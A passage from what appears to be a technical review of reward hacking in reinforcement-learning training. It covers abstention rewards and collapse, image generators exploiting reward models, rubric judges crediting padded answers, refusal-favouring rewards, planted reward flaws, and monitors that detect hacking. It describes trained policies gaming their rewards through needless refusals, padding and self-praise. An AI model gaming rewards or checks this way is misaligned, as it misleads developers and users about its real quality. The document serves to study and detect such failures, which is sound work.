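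Smaller changes in weight had similar effects. When Wu and colleagues lowered only the relevance weight, from 0.4 to 0.3 and then 0.2, the average length rose from 75 to 99 and then 110, and the share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76% to 86%. The short answers at the highest relevance weight may partly reflect errors in the relevance scorer, which agreed with annotators on only 70% of sentence parts. All 20 disagreements in a sample concerned background information, which a policy drops when it writes shorter answers.

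### Scoring "I don't know"

For questions with one right answer, a reward can treat an abstention differently from a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention a. A model with probability p of being right expects 2p − 1 from answering, so it should answer if

p > (1 + a)/2.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four values of a, the reward for abstaining, and tested it with retrieved documents on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Their binary reward treats abstentions as wrong answers, so a = −1.

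| Reward for abstaining | Should answer if p exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

An accuracy reward that counts only right answers thus makes the policy guess almost always, which is the opposite of precision's effect. As the reward for abstaining rises from −1 to 0, abstentions rise by 23.8 points and wrong answers fall by 20.1, so most of the new abstentions replace mistakes. From 0 to 0.5, abstentions rise by another 9.7 points, but 6.1 of those points replace right answers.

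Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward, a = 0, works best and that a positive one encourages too many abstentions. But they judge this by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is exactly what the neutral reward measures. If an abstention is worth half a right answer, the policy trained with a = 0.5 scores higher, about 52 to 49. It gives up more right answers because, under its reward, abstaining earns more on average unless it is at least 75% sure.

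*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward with a more obvious flaw. A right answer and an explicit expression of uncertainty both earn 1, and a wrong answer earns 0, so a policy could earn the maximum by expressing uncertainty on every question. After training, however, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of questions in the PopQA benchmark and 27.5% in GPQA.

A KL penalty would explain why the policy kept answering. In the tilting formula, right answers and abstentions get the same multiplier, so their relative odds match the reference policy's and only wrong answers become rarer. Suppose the reference policy answers one question right 60% of the time, answers it wrong 35% of the time and abstains 5% of the time. Removing the wrong answers leaves 92% right answers and 8% abstentions. If another question starts at 5% right answers, 85% wrong answers and 10% abstentions, the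 result is 33% right answers and 67% abstentions. The policy abstains in sensible places because the reference policy was rarely right there, even though the reward scores right answers and abstentions equally.

### Silence from a sound reward

A policy can also learn to refuse every question even though its reward favours answering some of them, as in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* by Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026). A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability p of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4.5, this threshold is about 82%.

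In an invented example, a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. Answering earns an average of 0.45 points on the easier questions and −2.85 on the harder ones. If the model answers everything, it averages −1.2. The best policy answers only the easier half and averages 0.225. But the quickest way to improve may be to answer fewer questions of both kinds, which raises the average up to 0. A developer watching the reward would see steady progress while the model stopped answering questions it could get right.

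Che and colleagues show why further training, or the KL penalty, can fail to bring the answers back. If the model answers with probability s, both the reward's push on the tendency to answer and the KL penalty's pull towards the reference policy are multiplied by s(1 − s). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so both are weak when the model rarely answers. The proof assumes that answering everything loses points on average and that different questions share a limited internal signal for whether to answer. If the model could adjust its tendency to answer each question separately, it would not collapse.

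The proof covers simplified policies, but Che and colleagues also observed the collapse in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Within ten training steps, the model stopped answering questions it could still solve. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar "abstention collapse" with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Once every sampled response to a question is an abstention, they all earn the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from comparing them. The collapse isn't inevitable, since Wei and colleagues' policies kept answering when trained with the same 1, 0 and −1 rewards.

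To fix this, Che and colleagues make the model answer every question during training and state its confidence, and they reward it for both accuracy and well-calibrated confidence. The developer then withholds answers below a chosen confidence level. This improved coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

### When saying less is a defect

An abstention is correct if nobody could know the answer. Lin and colleagues scored "I have no comment" 1 out of 1 for informativeness when the question was who won the 2032 presidential election, but only 0.1 when it was what happens if you smash a mirror. Whether a trained policy should abstain also depends on what the model itself can answer. Abstaining was clearly better on the CRAG questions that almost none of the methods got right. Wei and colleagues' policy abstained on 84.5% of them and was wrong on the rest, whereas some other methods were wrong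 nearly every time.

In the same experiments, R-Tuning, which trains models to imitate "I don't know" on questions they can't answer, led the model to abstain on 91.3% of grade-school maths problems, although it had solved 83% of them before training. No reward was involved, so even a clearly excessive rate of abstention doesn't have to come from a flawed reward. Comparing the policy with the reference policy on the same questions reveals the lost ability. Scoring the right answers and the abstentions with the training reward helps show whether the reward favoured abstaining over answering correctly.

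Between these extremes, the right number of abstentions depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, a model that is 70% sure should answer when λ = 1 and abstain when λ = 4.5. A developer might choose λ = 1 for a trivia game and λ = 4.5 for a medical assistant, so the same "I don't know" could be a defect in the game but intended behaviour in the assistant.

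## Image defects specific to each reward model

Damage to a picture is often obvious at once, while it can take many answers to notice that a language model has become vague or overconfident. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps to produce a picture. When developers train one on a single reward, its pictures tend to change in ways that suggest which features earn a high reward.

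*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration with rewards based on file size. The model removed backgrounds and smoothed the rest when small files scored best, and added fine noise and sharp edges when large files did. A third reward compared the prompt with another model's description of the picture, and pictures of animals playing chess or riding bikes became more cartoon-like. The describing model may have recognised cartoons more easily, which would be a bias in the reward, but it may also be that the generator's original training data showed such scenes mostly as cartoons.

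*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses visible defects to decide which of several rewards to remove during training. This is much closer to a working diagnostic than printing sample answers beside Pareto fronts for text models.

### Four rewards for images

The system starts with four rewards. CLIP, trained on captioned images without preference data, measures how well an image matches a text. HPS is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images. ICT and HP come from the same team's earlier paper, *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). ICT, short for "image-contained text", measures how much of the prompt appears in the image. HP, short for "high preference", scores the image without using the prompt.

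The earlier paper argues that CLIP undervalues detailed images, because its score behaves roughly like

I(image; prompt)/√(I(prompt) · I(image)).

The numerator is the information that the image and prompt share, and the denominator contains the total information in each. If the prompt asks for a cat, adding a detailed garden behind it increases the information in the image but not the shared information, so the score falls. ICT's training labels avoid this by dividing the CLIP score by a threshold and capping the result at 1, so extra detail doesn't lower the label once an image matches the prompt well enough.

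Ba and colleagues call ICT and HP strong rewards and the other two weak, based on how accurately they predict human preferences. The reported accuracies roughly average three comparisons:

| Reward | Chosen image over rejected one | New image over chosen one | New image over rejected one | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% | 63.8% | 60.3% |
| HPS | 67.0% | 71.6% | 80.0% | 72.9% |
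| ICT | 64.7% | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |
| HP | 65.0% | 100% | 100% | 88.5% |

People compared only the chosen and rejected images. The new image came from a recent generator, using a prompt that language models had expanded, and the test counts it as better by definition. The researchers trained ICT and HP on this same ranking, so their perfect scores are unsurprising. On the choices people made, all four rewards have accuracies within three points of each other, and HPS has the highest. The strong rewards may still be better, but these accuracies are poor evidence that they are harder to exploit.

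### Training on CLIP alone

Ba and colleagues train the generator with a method from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023). Since the rewards are neural networks, the method can calculate how each small change to the generator would affect the score, and adjust the generator accordingly. The usual loss is

C − Σ w_k R_k(image),

where R_k is the score from reward k, w_k its weight and C a constant. There is no KL penalty, so the learning rate and the number of steps largely determine how far the generator drifts.

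Ba and colleagues blame reward hacking partly on using the same constant C for every prompt, although some prompts allow higher scores than others. But changing C doesn't change the gradient, so it can't affect what the model learns. The more likely problem is that the loss keeps falling as scores rise, even past the highest score a good image can get.

In a run with all the weight on CLIP, the average CLIP score had risen by 7.3% by step 400 and the ICT score by 6.2%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. These percentages understate the fall in HP relative to the rise in CLIP. In another of the team's runs, HP scores for images of the same prompt had a standard deviation of only about 0.001. By that measure, HP fell by about 30 standard deviations, while CLIP rose by about half of one. Either the images had become much worse or they were so unusual that HP's scores meant little.

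The 2025 paper reports that training with CLIP as the only reward left the generator largely unable to match prompts, even though CLIP is meant to reward matching the prompt. The overall score on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects, numbers and colours, fell from 0.69 to 0.13, and the success rate on single-object prompts fell from 99% to 38%. ICT might not have detected this failure, since its labels derive from CLIP and its score rose together with CLIP's in the later run.

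### The defects and the monitoring loop

Ba and colleagues describe a typical defect for each reward. Overtraining on CLIP causes blur, pixelated textures and lost detail. HPS causes over-saturated colours, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes. HP leaves artefacts at edges and makes colour transitions too strong. ICT causes the mildest damage, with overly smooth transitions and a loss of depth. Human experts labelled the examples, and each reward's defect looked much the same under several training methods. However, the descriptions overlap, since HPS and HP both produce excessive colour, and CLIP's slight blur could be hard to tell from ICT's smoothness.

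Before the main training run, the researchers collect damaged images for each reward, and a vision-language model summarises what is wrong with them. The generator also makes 50 images for each prompt, and their scores determine that prompt's Pareto front. Training then moves the scores of new images towards this front using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the matched points are as close together overall as possible.

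Every 100 training steps, GPT-4o compares current images with one from the original generator and with stored examples of the four defects. It also receives written descriptions of the defects and a list of the rewards still in use. If it detects even slight damage, it identifies the reward responsible. The system then removes that reward and restores the previous checkpoint, a saved copy of the generator.

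In the reported run, GPT-4o found over-saturation, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes at step 200, so the system removed HPS and went back to step 100. GPT-4o found no defects at steps 300, 400 and 500. At step 600, it found pixelation and lost detail, so the system removed CLIP and went back to step 500. By step 800, the images had nearly stopped changing. Training then entered a second phase with only ICT and HP, in which better images from the current batch replaced the precomputed front as targets.

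### Joint domination and joint collapse

To measure the results, Ba and colleagues compare each image's scores with those of the original generator's image. For N images and K rewards, they define a joint domination rate (JDR) and a joint collapse rate (JCR):

JDR_K = (number of images that dominate the original)/N

JCR_K = (number of images that the original dominates)/N.

If four scores were each equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, both rates would be 1/16, or about 6%. The table gives results for the best checkpoint of each single-reward run and for the full method. The middle columns show how often an image beat the original on HP and HPS.

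| Training | HP wins | HPS wins | JDR, ICT and HP | JDR, all four | JCR, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT only | 36.8% | 48.7% | 20.6% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| HP only | 90.3% | 57.3% | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| CLIP only | 47.1% | 46.8% | 23.8% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| HPS only | 41.7% | 88.3% | 20.8% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| Full method | 85.2% | 61.7% | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

The full method's largest lead is on ICT and HP, the two rewards it kept training on, so that training explains part of the lead. The collapse rate also misses the most familiar kind of reward hacking. When a generator exploits HPS, its images score higher on HPS than before, so they can't count as joint collapses however bad they look. This may be why the HPS-only generator has a lower collapse rate than the HP-only one. The domination rate is more sensitive to hacking because a fall in any score disqualifies an image, but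 this also excludes images that make legitimate trade-offs.

The monitoring loop seems to help. Adding it to the first phase of training raised the joint domination rate on all four rewards from 7.4% to 14.9%. In a separate evaluation, people preferred the full method's images to the original generator's in 76% of comparisons and to the HP-only generator's in 61%. These results don't show that GPT-4o correctly identified the flawed rewards, because Ba and colleagues didn't try removing other rewards or restoring the checkpoint without removing any.

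### Did HPS cause the damage?

One of the paper's tables casts doubt on how the paper attributes reward hacking to particular reward models. The table follows a single prompt through a run in which human experts saw reward hacking caused by HPS from step 200 onward. Each score is an average over 50 images.

| Reward | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
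| ICT | 0.784 | 0.833 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| CLIP | 0.288 | 0.267 | 0.220 | 0.192 | 0.159 |
| HPS | 0.256 | 0.253 | 0.245 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
| HP | 0.7792 | 0.7796 | 0.7802 | 0.7799 | 0.7804 |

The HPS score drops by 12% and the CLIP score by 45%, while ICT rises by about 10% and HP rises slightly, by roughly one standard deviation. If the generator had been exploiting HPS, the HPS score should have risen, so these changes fit exploitation of ICT, possibly together with HP, better than exploitation of HPS. ICT scores also vary far more than HPS scores, so a loss that uses the raw scores would tend to give ICT more influence.

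This doesn't entirely rule out HPS as the cause. The table covers one prompt, and training may have raised HPS scores on others. Overtraining can also damage a generator so badly that it no longer scores well even on the reward it was trained on. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on HPS alone, and its metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. But its HPS score had risen first, whereas the HPS score in Ba and colleagues' table falls from the first interval onwards. Restarting training from step 100 twice, once without HPS and once without ICT, would show which removal prevents the damage.

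Ba and colleagues use the same table to argue that simple statistics can't replace GPT-4o. They tested the reward scores' mean, standard deviation and KL divergence from a reference distribution. At step 200 the divergence jumped for all four rewards, for example from 5.5 to 19.4 for CLIP and from 4.8 to 14.2 for HP. This indicated a problem but not its cause. They also found that averages differ too much between prompts to serve as a warning. At step 300, the average CLIP score was 0.14 for one prompt and 0.30 for another.

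Using the same prompts at every check would avoid that problem. The paper also finds no clear anomaly in the averages for a fixed prompt, yet by step 200 CLIP had fallen by 7% and ICT had risen by 6%. A rule that looked for rewards moving in opposite directions could have raised an alarm, and it would have pointed to ICT. It would also raise false alarms whenever two rewards conflicted for good reasons.

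GPT-4o agreed with human experts about whether an image showed reward hacking on 90.5% of 200 images, and two open models agreed on 87.5% and 84.0%. The paper reports no blind test in which people or models had to name the responsible reward from the image alone or find a planted flaw. During training, GPT-4o is told which rewards are active and must remove one whenever it detects damage, so it can't attribute the damage to another cause, such as a learning rate that was too high.

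### The same reward on other generators

Other experiments support part of the HPS description. Clark and colleagues found that HPS made images more colourful and less photorealistic, and Hong and colleagues saw over-saturated colours with a different generator. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) traced the colour bias to the reward's training data. In 1,000 pairs from the HPS dataset, GPT-4 rated the winning images 4.1 points higher for colour than the losing ones. In the dataset behind PickScore, another preference reward, the difference was −0.2. Only Ba and colleagues describe the vertical stripes.

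How visible the bias is depends on the generator. Yuan and colleagues trained two models that fill in missing parts of images, using either HPS or PickScore to choose the training pairs. BrushNet already produced vivid images. GPT-4 rated its colour 81.3 after training with HPS and 70.6 after training with PickScore, and the HPS images looked garish. FLUX.1 Fill produced plainer images. Its ratings were 71.0 and 69.8, and the HPS images looked good, so this model's results alone would have given little reason to suspect HPS.

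The training method also affects which defects appear. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares training on PickScore during the early part of noise removal, the late part and all of it. Annotators marked the worst of the three resulting images if it was over-saturated, too smooth or short of detail. Training only on the late part, which determines fine texture and colour, produced far more such images. Ba and colleagues train only the last two noise-removal steps, which may have contributed to the defects in their images. Their learning rate was also ten times that of their 2025 paper, where training on HPS mostly changed the colour tone and left the GenEval score at 0.69.

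### Comparing scores for clean and damaged images

Some defects occur with several different rewards. Hong and colleagues trained generators on four rewards: HPS, an object detector, a model that checks whether the image matches the prompt, and HPS combined with the detector. All four generators produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs. To find out why, the researchers scored 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one damaged. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, close to chance, and the object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. A separate aesthetic predictor scored the damaged image higher in 58% of pairs.

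These rewards mostly failed to penalise the damage, so removing one of them wouldn't correct the problem. Hong and colleagues instead added a reward for images without artefacts. For the smaller of their two HPS-trained generators, this raised GPT-4o's realism rating from 0.45 to 0.58.

*Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example in which the reward does favour the defect. The prompt asks for a black-and-white image, but HPSv3, a newer version of HPS, scores an attractive colour image above a black-and-white one. A policy trained on HPSv3 also learned to ignore small but important prompt details. One pair of images isn't enough to tell how common the error is, but comparing their scores links the policy's behaviour to the reward more directly than inspecting the policy's images could.

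## Scoring well on written criteria without answering better

A learned reward model returns a score without reasons, so researchers have to infer its flaws from outputs or test pairs. A rubric reward is easier to inspect. Each prompt comes with a list of written criteria, and a language model acting as judge decides which of them a response meets. If s_k is 1 when the response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is that criterion's weight, the reward is

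R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k.

Some rubrics also list faults, and a response earns points by avoiding them. Each criterion is therefore a small, separate reward, and a developer can raise its weight, lower it or set it to zero.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a 16-criterion rubric for a simple medical question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Some criteria require the ages, which are 1 to 4 with a peak at 2 to 3. Others require the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and two synonyms for the condition, each used at least twice. Two more require a short, focused answer. A single sentence with the two age ranges would answer the question but meet only four or five of the criteria.

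### Credit for criteria the response doesn't meet

A policy can raise its rubric score without improving if the judge credits its answers too generously. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. For reference scores, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both domains.

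With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't climb. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine, so using a larger policy didn't help here, unlike in Ball and Haupt's experiments with refusals.

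The rise could partly reflect how it was measured. Even after a policy stops improving, its answers vary between checkpoints, and the judge's mistakes vary with them. Mistakes then make up a larger share of the new credits, even if the judge errs no more often than before. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, are better evidence of harm. The HealthBench score of the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain.

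The researchers used GPT-5.4 to describe 53,447 false credits and a smaller model to sort them. In 36%, the criterion required several things and the response contained only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred a point or a reason that the response never stated. In the other 29%, the response mentioned a related idea or the general topic instead of the required claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Training seems to have made the judge's existing kinds of mistakes more frequent without introducing a new kind.

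Such answers can look thorough to someone who doesn't check them against the rubric. The damage became easier to see in Yang and colleagues' runs, which also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to detect the problem without a stronger judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses y, and calculate how much less likely the policy would be to write them without the rubric:

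gap = average per token of [log π(y|x) − log π(y|x, rubric)].

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without seeing the rubric what it would write if it could see it. In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. In the GPT-4o-mini runs, the gap peaked in the middle of training, while the training reward was still rising near the end. The method depends on the model's ability to follow a rubric it can see. The untrained model could already do this well, scoring higher with the medical rubrics in its prompt than any trained policy did without them.

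### Meeting the criteria with a worse answer

The gap is measured with the rubric as the standard, so it can't reveal a bad rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept shrinking until the end. The panel of three judges preferred the final policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the final policy 1.1 points higher for completeness but 2.9 lower for conciseness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 0.9 lower for factual correctness. Its answers were 2.8 times as long as the original model's.

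The rubric weights may explain this. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on the response being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A rubric with dozens of criteria can therefore still be close to an endpoint of the Pareto front, because nine tenths of its weight rewards adding content.

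However, the judges without rubrics were not neutral, because their instructions named conciseness as one of five qualities and told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The HealthBench score rose in this run, so two gold measures give conflicting results on whether the policy improved. The drop in factual correctness is a good reason to trust the judges more, because HealthBench also puts 76% of its weight on including content and could miss false additions. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link to the weights as correlational. Training again with more weight on correctness would test whether the link is causal.

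### All the weight on format or refusal

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, went further and tested a reward that left out correctness altogether. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer questions about images, using scoring rules instead of written rubrics. On chart questions, a reward for format alone rose 4.7 times while accuracy rose only 1.1 times. This gap is partly arithmetic, since accuracy that starts above 21% can't rise 4.7 times. But per unit of reward gained, accuracy improved by only 0.172, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that checked the answer. Even if it judged format correctly, the format reward was a poor proxy for accuracy because a well-formatted answer can be wrong.

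Another of their rewards depended mainly on whether the model refused. Refusing a risky request earned 3 points and answering it cost 3, while refusing a harmless request cost 1.5 and answering it earned 1.5. If the model thinks a request is risky with probability p, refusing pays better when

3p − 1.5(1 − p) > −3p + 1.5(1 − p), which means p > 1/3.

Of the 649 training requests, 234 (36%) were risky. A model that couldn't tell risky requests from the rest would therefore score higher by refusing everything. After training, a much larger judge model classed 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter policy's answers as reward hacking, against 18.3% for the 32-billion-parameter policy, which was presumably better at recognising risky requests. Also rewarding words shared with a reference answer reduced these figures to 25.5% and 11.9%.

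The judge labels needless refusals and generic answers as hacking, whatever their cause. To find out whether the reward was responsible, Yao and colleagues looked separately at the answers that the training reward scored higher than the model's answers from before reinforcement learning. In several settings, hacking was more common in this group than among all answers, so the reward was favouring many of the bad answers.

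They also tried to make the reward check the image by giving credit for naming objects in it. Hacking rose by 2 to 3 points at all four model sizes, which they attribute to superficial mentions of objects. But this version also penalised content words that appeared in neither the reference answer nor the list of objects, which could have discouraged good answers too. On chart questions, where a judge model checked the use of the image instead, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

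### Planting a known flaw

In all these experiments, researchers had to work out what the policy was exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed this uncertainty by adding a flaw themselves. Their reward is

biased score = clean score + α · b,

where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen habit in the response and 0 otherwise. The habits were particular words or phrases, a warm closing, praise for the response itself, and a fixed three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with α = 0.5 on two tasks, instruction following and medical questions. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the habit was in good answers and in other answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The last column gives the score on a benchmark for the same task.

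| Task | Rewarded habit | Hacking begins at step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Medical | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Medical | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Particular phrases | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
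| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

Within each task, the policy took longer to exploit habits that rarely accompanied good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a habit common in good answers becomes more frequent as those answers do, so the policy finds the bonus sooner. Self-praise was the last habit it exploited and the most damaging, so a short training run would have missed the worst flaw.

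The table leaves out two more runs because no hacking occurred in them. The policy never learned to add warm closings when following instructions or to use the three-part format in medical answers, probably because it rarely produced either at the start. Both rewards contained a known flaw with a large bonus, but it was not visible in the trained policies' outputs.

Wang and colleagues also repeated two runs with α at 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, a small weight sweep over a known flaw. In the medical run with particular phrases, a larger weight exposed the flaw sooner, with the habit reaching 20% of top-scoring answers at steps 139, 93 and 80 respectively. In the instruction run with the three-part format, the weight made almost no difference, and the habit reached 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169. The researchers explain that the format is hard for a small model, which managed it only 66% of the time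 when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other habits. The clean judge may also have given higher scores to three-part answers, in which case they would have spread without a bonus. Counting them in the run with no bonus would help settle this.

The known starting points also provide a test for detectors. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training logs, which include the prompts, answers and total scores but not the bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what habit has appeared, and counts how often the habit occurs at different steps to narrow down when it began. Its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, with 82 of those from the run in which the three-part format appeared gradually. The best general-purpose coding agent was off by 198 steps, and a monitor that read the policy's reasoning at fixed points missed three runs.

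The agent was better at identifying when hacking occurred than what kind it was. In the medical run with particular phrases, it cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence but labelled the problem length inflation. All six runs contained hacking, so the test could not measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

### Changing the weights at random

Yang and colleagues try to prevent rubric hacking by removing a random subset of the criteria at each training step, which amounts to changing the weights at random. If four criteria are equally important, each has a weight of 25%. Dropping two changes the weights to 50%, 50%, 0% and 0%, and the next step may drop a different pair. Within a step, the method scores all responses to a prompt on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The procedure yields a single policy, unlike a weight sweep.

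On average, the random weights favour the same responses as the full rubric. What changes is how reliably they do so. If each criterion drops out with probability f, the variance of a response's lead over the others in its group is

f(1 − f) · Σ w_k² δ_k²,

where δ_k is how far the response is above the group's average on criterion k. A lead of 1 point from a single criterion gives a sum of 1, while ten criteria contributing 0.1 each give a sum of only 0.1. Dropout should therefore slow down tricks that satisfy one criterion more than improvements across many. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. If it is right, dropout would do little against padding that touches on most of the rubric.

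They trained Qwen3 models against GPT-4o-mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge on separate benchmarks. The table shows average gold scores over steps 400 to 600, after the scores had peaked.

| Policy size | Medical, no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science, no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
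| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The medical gains are small, and one disappeared in a second run. The 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout scored 23.1 that time, about the same as without dropout. The science gains are larger, but each comes from a single run. In the 8-billion-parameter medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a score of 27.7, slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained at each step.

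For the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, stopping training early would have worked better than dropout. Without dropout, it peaked at 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, both higher than its scores late in training with dropout. But a developer needs a gold measure, or a substitute such as Mahmoud and colleagues' gap, to know when to stop.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. Three criteria in the nursemaid's elbow rubric concern the upper age limit. If each drops out half the time, all three are absent only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tested dropping similar criteria as a block, which raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, again mostly in single runs. Duplicates would also be a problem for someone choosing weights by hand, because setting one criterion's weight to zero would leave the others rewarding the same behaviour.

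### Choosing weights up to infinity

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did choose the weights by hand, using one rubric for all prompts. They had a language model turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback. They used the 89 items that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each scored a set of responses on these items and ranked the responses by how well they followed the constitution. The researchers then fitted weights that predicted each model's rankings from its scores.

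The weight on sycophancy, meaning changing a judgement to suit the user, was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The constitution discourages sycophancy, so the positive weight suggested a flaw in Gemma's rankings, which the researchers could see before training a policy. It is not conclusive, though, because the 89 items overlap, and the weight on sycophancy could partly reflect another quality that tends to occur with it.

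Gaebler and colleagues tested what the weights do by raising selected ones in steps, up to infinity. An infinite weight means choosing the responses with the best score on the selected items and using the remaining reward only to break ties. An ordinary endpoint of a Pareto front has no such tie-break.

Penalising sycophancy made all three models' ratings of a text depend less on whether the user claimed to like it. The penalty worked even for GPT-OSS, whose fitted reward already discouraged sycophancy, so this result doesn't confirm the diagnosis for Gemma. Some dependence remained even at infinite weight, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic response a better score. Raising the weight on helpfulness made answers to harmful requests both more helpful and more harmful. Scores on general tests of knowledge and instruction following changed little across the weights.

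The training method partly explains these mild results at extreme weights. Gaebler and colleagues picked the highest-scoring response from a fixed pool and fine-tuned the model to imitate it, rather than using reinforcement learning. For a harmful request, the pool usually held four responses: two from an existing dataset, a softened rewrite and a refusal. Even with an infinite weight, the method could select only one of those four, so the policy couldn't find a new way to exploit the grader. The researchers acknowledge that stronger optimisation, with the policy writing its own candidates, might still lead to reward hacking.

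## Telling a flawed reward from other causes of bad endpoint outputs

A bad output at an endpoint is evidence of a flawed reward only if the reward scores it above a better output that training could have reached. Bad outputs often have other causes. The developer may have left a quality out of the rewards, the reward may have scored the bad output and a better one equally, the policy may have drifted into unfamiliar text, training may have failed, or one reward may have dominated another because its scores vary more. These causes need different repairs, and each can be tested for.

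### A quality the developer left out

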